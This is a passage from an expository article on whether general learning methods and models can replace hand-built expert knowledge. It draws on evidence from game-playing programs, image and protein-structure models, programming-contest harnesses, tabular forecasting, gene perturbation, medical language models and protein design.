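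Testing on ordinary held-back records may therefore miss a bad assumption, but testing on records from just beyond the training range can detect it. In repeated trials with a sine wave and four candidate representations, ordinary cross-validation picked the right representation 81% of the time, while testing just beyond the training range picked it every time. The brickworks could similarly train on records from its cooler hours and test on those from its hottest. A team without a kiln engineer could compare assumptions this way, as long as a good one is among the candidates and the process does not change abruptly at some higher temperature, as it does when bricks slump.

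Aaronson and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they call sparsity: the right answer depends on only a few of the available features. Their theorem covers yes/no tasks in which the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k of n features. With enough examples, any such rule that fits the training data perfectly will probably also have an error of at most ε on the new data, provided that the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution there. All the other features can change in any way at all. The number of examples needed grows roughly as

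(d + k log n) / ε

where d measures how flexible the rules are once someone has fixed which k features they may use. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, irrelevant features cost little. For k = 3, going from 10,000 features to 20,000 raises k log n only from about 28 to 30, using natural logarithms.

This explains the cat and dog photographs better than the earlier bound does. A rule that ignores the corner pixel keeps its guarantee when the pixel turns yellow, while a rule that uses the pixel does not. Sparsity favours the first rule because that rule depends on fewer features. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find that rule, and it takes the list of features as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the difficulty of choosing those features in 1946 with the word "grue", which in this paper's version means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. All emeralds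 seen so far are both green and grue, and "green" seems simpler only to someone who already treats colour and date as separate features.

Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, so the list of features no longer has to be exactly right. The guarantee still has a demanding condition, which is that the features that matter must be distributed as they were in the training data. A kiln model could keep its guarantee if the factory changed its shift pattern, as long as shifts did not affect whether bricks crack and the model ignored them. It would lose the guarantee at 1,200 °C, because temperature affects cracking and its distribution would no longer match the log.

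## Experiments that replace hand-built knowledge with data and computing power

Every learner needs assumptions, but the theorems don't establish how many of them must come from people who know the field. Researchers can investigate this by removing some of the built-in knowledge from a system and measuring how its performance changes. If the new system does as well, it didn't need that knowledge, at least with that much data and computing power. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* predicts that this will happen repeatedly.

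The results can be hard to interpret, because researchers often change several things at once. Projects also still involve experts after hand-built knowledge is removed from the network, because somebody has to supply the examples and a way to score the answers.

### Go, chess and shogi

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo relied on Go expertise in several ways. Its engineers first trained it to imitate expert players' moves, gave it hand-designed features of each position, and had it judge positions partly by playing them out to the end with a fast, simple method for choosing moves.

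The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed all of this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. A single network received the recent positions of the stones and produced a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of who would win.

Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explored 1,600 simulated continuations. It favoured moves that the network rated highly, moves that had led to good positions so far, and moves that it had rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, π, which usually picked much stronger moves than the network did alone. When the game ended, the rules fixed the result *z*, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights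 *w* to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖w‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and the last discourages large weights. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gives each of two moves a probability of 0.5, but the search spends 80% of its simulations on one and 20% on the other, the middle term is 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The next search starts from these better guesses, so the training examples improve without new data from people.

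After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program used 48. The score does not measure the value of dropping human knowledge, because the network's design had also improved in ways that involved no knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues tested these design changes separately, training every network on the same games. A newer type of layer from image recognition added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging two separate networks into one added roughly another 600.

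AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the hand-designed features and the simple move-picker, and it began by imitating people. A larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training.

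The paper lists the knowledge of Go that remained. The program had the complete rules, and its network's structure matched the board's grid. Because rotated and reflected positions are equivalent, the program could also turn each position into eight training examples. The team chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for training because the usual systems do not give a clear result if a game stops before the boundaries of each player's territory are settled.

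In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then dropped the rotations and reflections, which do not apply to chess or shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
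| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times required 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. In Go, AlphaZero won without using the board's symmetry, but it had played over four times as many training games as its opponent, a fairly direct substitution of data for knowledge.

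Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that combined hand-designed features with search methods refined over decades. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. AlphaZero still had the rules of each game, including special inputs for castling and repeated positions. When its designers replaced a chess-specific way of encoding moves with a plain list of all possible moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

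*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which planned ahead using a model it had learned. AlphaZero had used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero's model predicted only what planning required, such as good moves and likely results. MuZero remained superhuman at the three board games and achieved better results than any earlier system on a collection of Atari video games. It still relied on the real games to supply the legal moves in the current position and determine who had won.

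These results are evidence that one general-purpose method can learn many different tasks, but not that one trained model can perform them all. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

These results do not show that chess knowledge had become useless. AlphaZero used none of Stockfish's specialised techniques, and Silver and colleagues thought some of them would probably have made it stronger. In 2020, Stockfish's developers did the reverse, adding a small neural network to judge positions while keeping their chess-specific search. Stockfish has since beaten Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in several championship finals.

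### Images

In image recognition, the main piece of built-in knowledge was convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and feeds them to a transformer, a type of network developed for language. An operation called attention lets each part of the input draw on every other part. The network has to learn from examples which squares are neighbours and how to use that information. Almost the only built-in knowledge of pictures left was the cutting into squares and an adjustment for images of different sizes.

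Whether this worked depended on the amount of data. With ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The team then pretrained both kinds on portions of a Google collection of 300 million images. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed, but with 90 million it did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. With the full collection, the best vision transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network that took about four times as much computing power to pretrain.

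Later work suggests that convolutional networks still perform well when data are plentiful. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, and the networks performed about as well as vision transformers with similar computing budgets. Convolution was therefore unnecessary at large scale but did no visible harm, and it was a clear advantage when data were scarce. A brickworks with a few thousand photographs of cracked bricks has little data by this standard, unless it starts from a pretrained network.

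### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence far more accurately than earlier programs. Its designers built in several ideas from biology and geometry.

AlphaFold 2 uses a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the protein with related proteins from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, their amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 also keeps a pair representation, a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids that describes how the two are related. Triangular updates then make these pairs consistent. For example, if A is 4 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 9 apart, so the network uses the numbers for A and B and for B and C to update those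 for A and C.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, a project at Apple, removed all three and used ordinary transformer blocks. They trained the network by flow matching, a technique from image generation. The training program takes the true coordinates *x* of a protein's atoms and mixes them with random noise ε:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The network's inputs are the mixture, the amino-acid sequence and *t*, which lies between 0 and 1. It learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the true structure. To fold a new protein, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few hundred small steps. Some earlier models were built so that rotating a protein could not change the prediction. SimpleFold had to learn this from randomly rotated training structures.

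SimpleFold still relied on some biological knowledge. Its input sequences first passed through ESM2, a language model pretrained on protein sequences, and it took the typical local shape of each amino acid from a rule-based chemistry program. Its training also included a penalty based on LDDT, a measure protein scientists use to check the distances between nearby atoms. When Wang and colleagues left this penalty out of the final stage of training, the overall shapes were just as accurate, but the score for local detail fell from 0.767 to 0.711.

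The comparison used two sets of proteins with known structures. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins, and CASP14, which is harder, has 70 from a blind prediction contest. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape of each predicted structure matches the known one, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Training structures, for SimpleFold | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | | 0.863 | 0.845 |
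| ESMFold | | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Experiments and specialised models' predictions | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters | Experiments and specialised models' predictions | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters | Experiments and its own predictions | 0.805 | 0.649 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters | Experiments only | 0.785 | 0.606 |

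The largest SimpleFold reached 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22 but only 85% on CASP14, the harder set. Like SimpleFold, ESMFold uses a protein language model in place of alignments, but it keeps the pair representation and triangular updates. Its scores were close to SimpleFold's, slightly higher on CAMEO22 and slightly lower on CASP14. This suggests that the pair representation and triangular updates are unnecessary for single proteins, and that the alignments account for much of AlphaFold 2's lead on the harder set. The comparison was not controlled, because the models also differed in size and training data.

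SimpleFold did better against AlphaFold 2 on proteins for which alignments provide little information. On 62 computer-designed proteins, it scored 0.852 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.831. On 77 natural proteins with no known relatives, both did badly, scoring 0.433 and 0.430 respectively. SimpleFold and ESMFold also made similar mistakes on some proteins, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the language model that both use.

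The training data weaken the claim that general methods can replace specialised design. The largest SimpleFold model learned from about 160,000 experimentally determined structures and nearly 8.9 million predicted by earlier models. About 98% of its examples came from AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, which had the parts that SimpleFold left out. Even in the final training stage, which used only the higher-quality data, AlphaFold 2 had predicted more than 60% of the structures.

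Wang and colleagues tested whether their design works only when it is trained on the predictions of specialised models. They trained a medium-sized version on experimental structures alone, used it to predict structures for the sequences the specialised models had covered, trained a new version on its most confident predictions, and then repeated the process. As the last three rows of the table show, this recovered roughly half of the benefit of the specialised models' predictions. The design therefore does not depend entirely on those predictions, but they did help, and even with them SimpleFold did not match AlphaFold 2.

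Triangular updates also remain in use for a harder problem, which is predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Triangular attention, one form of these updates, is a core part of AlphaFold 3 and similar models that make these predictions, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input size requires eight times as much. *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a faster version of triangular attention. Together with a companion improvement, the new version made training steps on the largest inputs 1.73 times as fast as with one of the existing versions in OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart of AlphaFold 3.

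This work does not prove that such models need triangular attention, because Ran and colleagues compared ways of computing it, not models with and without it. But Wang and colleagues tested SimpleFold only on single protein chains, so it is an open question whether plain transformer blocks would do as well on combinations of molecules. For now, developers of models for such combinations still spend computing power on triangular attention.

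### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth 100 points and made up of subtasks of varying difficulty. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. A language model can write thousands of candidate programs, so its score depends heavily on which ones are submitted.

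OpenAI entered a system named o1-ioi in the 2024 contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its engineers gave the model extra training on programming problems and wrote a detailed strategy for using it. The system split each problem into subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It ran the programs on test inputs the model had written, grouped those with identical outputs, and ranked the groups with a formula the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted programs in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks. Software that surrounds a model in this way is called a harness. It gives the model inputs and tools and passes on its actions.

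The system scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could therefore write enough good programs, but the harness could not reliably select them.

OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the same problems without the hand-written strategy. The model received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs, and a simple rule submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. It had developed some checking methods of its own during training. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of a faster candidate solution.

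o3 clearly did not need the hand-written strategy. But it also had more training and more recent data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from its own checking and how much from writing better initial programs. The strategy might still have helped o3, since OpenAI did not report a test of the two together.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA isolated the effect of selection by comparing several ways of choosing from the same programs. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. Random choice scored 300.10. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule much like OpenAI's for o3, scored only 277.36. A hand-designed procedure called GenCluster scored 446.75, above the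 gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It grouped programs by their behaviour, as o1-ioi had done, and then asked the model to judge contests between the groups.

The hand-built part added almost 150 points to this model's score, and the model would not have reached gold without it. A simple rule that was good enough for one model did worse than chance for another. Whether a team can do without hand-built selection seems to depend on how good its model already is, and the team can only find out by testing that model.

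By 2026 the gap had become small. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using NVIDIA's model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC. In the general procedure, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the harness submits ten that differ from one another. The model then sees the scores for each subtask and tries again, for five rounds. For the 2026 olympiad the team built a competition-specific version. They chose a better source of training examples by testing on the previous year's problems, made the model faster but somewhat less accurate, and had it write 1,000 programs in the final round, where they used a more elaborate method to choose among them.

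| System at IOI 2026 | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Competition-specific version, one live run | 535.40 |
| General procedure, average of five later runs | 521.72 (range 495.0 to 545.8) |
| Best human contestant | 498.27 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 361.12 |

The competition-specific version scored 13.68 points more than the average of the general procedure's runs, but at least one general run beat it. The competition-specific version had only one live run, so the difference could easily be luck. That run and the average of the general runs were both above the best human score, although at least one general run was slightly below it.

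"General" has a narrow meaning here, because NVIDIA had fine-tuned the underlying model on worked solutions to contest problems. On a single attempt at the 2025 problems, such tuning raised a small model's score from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points, but raised the much larger Ultra model's only from 45.5% to 50.7%. GLM-5.2, a language model that NVIDIA had not tuned, scored 66.0%. When the team trained Ultra on GLM-5.2's solutions, its score rose to 59.4%. The specialised model thus learned from a more general one, the reverse of what happened in protein folding.

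The contests still supplied a great deal of expert knowledge. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, many from two decades of competitions, along with test cases and reference solutions. People who knew the field had written those problems and decided what counted as a correct answer. The olympiad's organisers had also divided each problem into subtasks, so the model could learn from partial scores. On the 2025 olympiad, five rounds of this feedback raised Ultra's average score from 343.9 to 502.0. At a university contest that reported only whether a program passed or failed, the same procedure raised the average from 9.0 to 9.6 of 12 problems solved after two rounds, with no further improvement.

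## General models compared with specialist models in narrow fields

Most teams cannot remove built-in knowledge from a system piece by piece, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, so they have to choose between finished systems. The most direct evidence for that choice comes from tests that compare a general model or a large network with a specialist model or a simple formula on the same data. The results differ sharply between forecasting from tables, predicting gene activity, answering medical questions and designing proteins.

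Comparisons between general and specialist models depend on the baseline, the method researchers measure a new one against. Even a large lead over a badly tuned or outdated baseline is weak evidence.

### Tables of measurements

The brickworks' log is tabular data, in which each row is a record and each column a measurement. Gradient-boosted decision trees are the established method for such data. A decision tree sorts records into groups by yes/no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 980 °C, and gives one forecast for each group. Boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain. If the first tree forecasts 9.0 tonnes for an hour that yielded 9.5, the next tree is fitted to the remaining error of 0.5 tonnes.

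In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) compared tree-based models with deep networks, using an extensive random search to find good settings for both. The trees were still more accurate on medium-sized tables, and they were faster to train. The team then altered the data in several ways to see what affected the gap. Deleting uninformative columns narrowed it, which suggests that trees are better at ignoring irrelevant measurements. The test was fair and the baseline strong, so the result is evidence against the claim that a single general-purpose method is best for every task.

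The order has since reversed, largely because of pretraining. TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022, is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. An engineer gives it labelled records together with the new rows, and it makes its predictions in one pass, without any change to its weights. It needs no column names, so it can treat kiln temperatures and blood pressures alike. The first version handled only small tables. The second appeared in *Nature* in early 2025, and *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, a newsletter article, describes it as the first version to be a serious competitor.

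The main public test is TabArena, which its developers update as new models appear. Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 models about 25 million times in all. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, gives the breakdown: 30 yes/no tasks, 8 with more than two classes and 13 with a numerical answer. Each type of task has its own error measure, and the leaderboard combines the results into Elo ratings. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* gives the standings for the 36 smaller datasets on 10 June 2026, from which these rows come:

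| Model | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Network pretrained on other tables | 1642 |
| RealMLP | Network trained afresh on each dataset | 1483 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1389 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1362 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1324 |

TabPFN-3 rated 253 points higher than LightGBM, which means it should win on about 81% of datasets. Tree models such as LightGBM are a strong baseline here because they were rated with tuned settings and several models combined. RealMLP also rated higher than the tree models, and its margin of error does not overlap with LightGBM's.

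Pretrained models also did well in other tests. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes TabBench V2, which has 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows, and reports a win rate of about 83% for the newest pretrained models, measured by accuracy. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, tested 13 models on 19 datasets. A pretrained model called LimiX-2 came first with 1503 points, TabPFN-3.5 came third with 1363, and LightGBM scored 673. That gap probably overstates the pretrained models' advantage, because XGBoost finished below logistic regression, a much simpler method, which may mean that the trees had little tuning.

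For tables, the evidence now favours the one-model version of the claim, within limits. TabPFN works across fields but is specialised for one format, and someone still has to decide which columns to record. TabArena and TabBench draw their training and test rows from the same distribution, so neither measures predictions outside it, such as a forecast for 1,200 °C.

### Gene perturbation

Biologists learn what genes do by perturbing them, which means turning a gene's activity up or down and measuring the effect on other genes. There are too many combinations to test in a laboratory, so a model that predicted the results would save a great deal of work. Several groups have pretrained large networks on measurements from millions of single cells, partly to make such predictions.

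In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five such networks and two other deep models with formulas kept as simple as possible. In their first dataset, experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

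The additive baseline used none of the data on pairs. It adds the separate effects of genes A and B to the activity in untreated cells:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_control

The formula forecasts a gene's activity when genes A and B are both active by adding their separate effects to its level in untreated cells. If the gene measures 2.0 on a logarithmic scale in untreated cells, 2.6 when A is active and 2.3 when B is active, the forecast for both together is 2.9. The error for a pair was the square root of the summed squared differences between forecast and measurement over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

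Additive forecasts cannot, by definition, detect interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not predict. A deep model might still be useful if it could detect them. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, but no model identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the networks gave the same forecast whichever genes the experimenters had activated.

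The team also tested predictions for single genes that were absent from the perturbation training data, using three more datasets with 134, 210 and 24 such genes. None of the deep models consistently beat the average of the training perturbations. A linear model that took its description of each perturbation from experiments on a different cell type consistently beat every other approach. Pretraining on perturbation data therefore helped more than pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells, which added little.

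These baselines were deliberately weak, so performing worse than them is stronger evidence against a model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also asked the models' developers to review the code, to reduce the risk that they had run a model badly. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Earlier, more favourable results came from comparisons with weaker baselines. *GEARS*, one of the seven models, performed best in its own developers' tests, but *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared it with a no-change forecast, an older deep model and a method based on an inferred gene network, not with the average of the training data. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer also found, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, that a simple baseline beat the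 leading deep models. *Systema* extended the comparison to ten datasets, where simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models.

The main reply concerns the choice of metric. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, accepts that many benchmarks favour simple baselines but cites several newer ones with metrics on which the pretrained networks do better. It describes the jury as "still out" and argues that the metric should depend on the intended use. This is a reasonable objection to dismissing the pretrained networks altogether, but a laboratory would need to know which metric suited its purpose before buying one. On the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports in 2026 that a method without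 a neural network did at least as well as deep models on four datasets.

### Medical language models

BloombergGPT was an early example of a specialist language model that general models overtook. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023 on a mixture of financial documents and general text. GPT-4, which had no special adaptation to finance, soon did better on most of the public financial tests that researchers gave to both.

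In 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used prompting alone to get GPT-4, a general model, to outperform a medically tuned one. They gave GPT-4 similar questions with worked solutions, had it reason before answering, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer choices in different orders. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 86.5% for Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 was a strong baseline, but the two models differed in much more than medical tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that tuning.

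Comparing a medical model with the general model from which its developers made it isolates the effect of tuning better. The results are mixed:

- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, found a significant difference for only one pair of models.
- *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) used a test based on clinical records, MR-Bench. Several medical models that had gained on exam-style questions did worse on it than their general originals.
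- *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical tuning improved scores on the majority of its benchmarks.

The MR-Bench team offers the likely explanation for its result that developers tune medical models largely on exam questions and synthetic data, so tuning helps most when the test resembles that material. The *Medmarks* team expects tuning to improve the best general models too, but this is a hypothesis.

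A hospital is more likely to compare a medical model with the best general model it can rent, and in that comparison the general models have clearly done better. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and GPT-5.2, a general model, led with 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. Large general models also did much better than small medical ones on MR-Bench, though they reached only about 60%. However, most of the medical models were far smaller than their rivals. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9% on *LiveMedBench*, about the same as Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. These results show that scale can outweigh medical tuning, but not that tuning is useless at equal scale.

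The ranking can change again when the specialist system is a finished product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), nearly 150 US specialists from 30 fields compared answers blind. They rated a clinical tool, OE, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness, sourcing and ease of verification. These were strong, recent general models, though the paper notes that prompts tailored to each one might have improved their results. The questions also reflected the needs of people who already use a clinical platform. Sourcing and ease of verification depend partly on what literature a system can search, so some of OE's lead may come from the system built around its model.

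An earlier study found general tools ahead of specialised ones, including OE, on several rated qualities. The disagreement continues. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both a paper in which general models beat clinical tools on medical benchmarks and a reply that limited benchmarks restrict such conclusions. Large general models clearly do better on multiple-choice exams, but the evidence doesn't yet show which kind of model is better at answering the questions doctors ask at work.

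### When the test is in the training data

Exam scores raise a further problem because language models are pretrained on much of the public web, which includes many exam questions and their answers. Researchers call a test contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data, so the score no longer measures generalisation.

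Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in a general model's pretraining text. The model correctly answers all 300 and 420 (60%) of the other 700, for a score of 72%. A specialist model trained only on hospital records, which contained none of the questions, scores 66% on both groups. The general model's overall score is 6 percentage points higher, even though it does 6 points worse on the questions that were new to it.

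General models are more exposed to test contamination than models with a small, well-documented training set, because hardly anyone can search all of their pretraining text for test questions. Most medical language models have the same problem, because their developers started from a general model that may already have trained on those questions.

Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the general models' lead in medicine, because they still outperformed specialist models on *LiveMedBench*, which was designed to be free of contamination. Scores on *LiveMedBench* are far lower than on MedQA, but the questions and marking also differ, so the drop does not measure how much leaked questions had helped.

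In the gene study, leakage could only have favoured the neural networks, which lost to the additive formula. To run one of them, UCE, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to insert the measured activity of the perturbed genes into its input, which they accepted might give it an unfair advantage. The original TabPFN avoided leakage by learning from artificial tables, which cannot contain the answers to a real dataset. Developers have adapted some later versions, such as RealTabPFN, using real tables, so it is worth checking whether those tables overlap with the test datasets.

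### Protein design

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many drugs work this way. Designers usually chain several specialist models. One generates a three-dimensional shape, another generates an amino acid sequence that should fold into it, and others predict whether the result will bind.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, presents general models that do parts of protein design with reasoning and ordinary code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins, called minibinders, for five human targets, and OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of them. Thirty-five (10.9%) showed evidence of binding: 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA.

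The 10.9% hit rate depended on both GPT-6.2 and specialist models. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates before anyone made them. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for known structures, and 85% of its designs for one target bound, as did 62% for another.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the minibinder result with that of RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023 whose developers had an overall hit rate of 19%, also for five targets. OpenAI acknowledges the lower figure but says that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs and what it counts as binding. The two experiments also shared only some of their targets, so the difference is suggestive at most.

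Computer-based tests gave very different results from one task to the next:

| Task | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required feature (MotifBench) | 43.7% success (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% success (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a structure from its sequence | TM-score of 0.38 (best unreleased OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

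On MotifBench, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI warns that memorisation may account for part of some scores, because the test structures were public. Memorisation is less likely to have affected the laboratory results, but it could still have done so. The new sequences for VEGF-A differed from the original binder at a median of 50% of positions, but those for PD-1 differed at only 15%.

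RFdiffusion is also an older specialist model. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper by the makers of a newer one, describes direct laboratory comparisons with RFdiffusion and reports minibinders for every target after testing only 30 to 100 designs per target. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced another specialist model that surpasses its predecessors. A general model's lead over RFdiffusion is evidence that general models have become capable in this field, but not that they have overtaken its best tools.

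A general model can also use specialist models as tools. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a cloud computing account and a prompt of about 16,000 words. The models chose where on each target to bind, installed open-source design tools, ran them for one or two days and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets and found that 354 (27%) bound, with at least one binder for 14 of the targets. For the protein RBX1, 28 of 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.

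Anthropic's 27% and OpenAI's 10.9% cannot be used to rank the two companies' models, because they come from different targets and laboratory methods. But Anthropic's result is good evidence that access to specialist tools helps a great deal. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the advance lies in orchestrating these tools through ordinary language, which lets people who are not protein designers use them. The work still relied on expertise, since about a third of the prompt was scientific guidance on what an experienced designer would do.

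### Why the order differs between fields

The four fields differ in how much task data is available, how noisy that data is, how closely it resembles the pretraining data, and how easy it is to check an answer.

| Field | Data for the task | Link to pretraining | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Hundreds to many thousands of rows | Artificial tables in the same format | Very low, using held-back rows |
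| Gene perturbation | Dozens to about 1,500 perturbations, with noisy measurements | Weak, since most cells were unperturbed | A new experiment |
| Medical questions | Vast amounts of text, but less access to patient records | Strong for exams, weaker for records | Low for exams, high for real advice |
| Protein binders | Many known structures, but few tested designs for most targets | Public papers, code and structures | Low for software filters, high for the laboratory |

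Noise and small samples explain why a crude formula can predict better than a flexible network. Suppose a perturbation changes a gene's activity by 0.1, and single measurements vary randomly by about 0.5. A forecast of no change is wrong by 0.1. An estimate from four measurements typically misses by 0.5/√4 = 0.25, so a model that learns the effect from them does worse than one that ignores it. The two errors are equal at 25 measurements, and with 100 the estimate's typical error falls to 0.05. A flexible network can improve on the crude forecast by learning such effects only when there are enough measurements to separate them from the noise, or when pretraining supplies a good guess about them.

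That guess has to be relevant to the task. Data from millions of unperturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but contain little direct evidence of what happens when an experimenter changes one. This fits the finding that perturbation data from another cell type helped more. The same reasoning may explain GPT-6's low score at predicting structures. Text and code contain a lot about how proteins behave, but ESMFold2 and SimpleFold were trained specifically on proteins. In medicine, exam questions resemble public text much more than patient records do.

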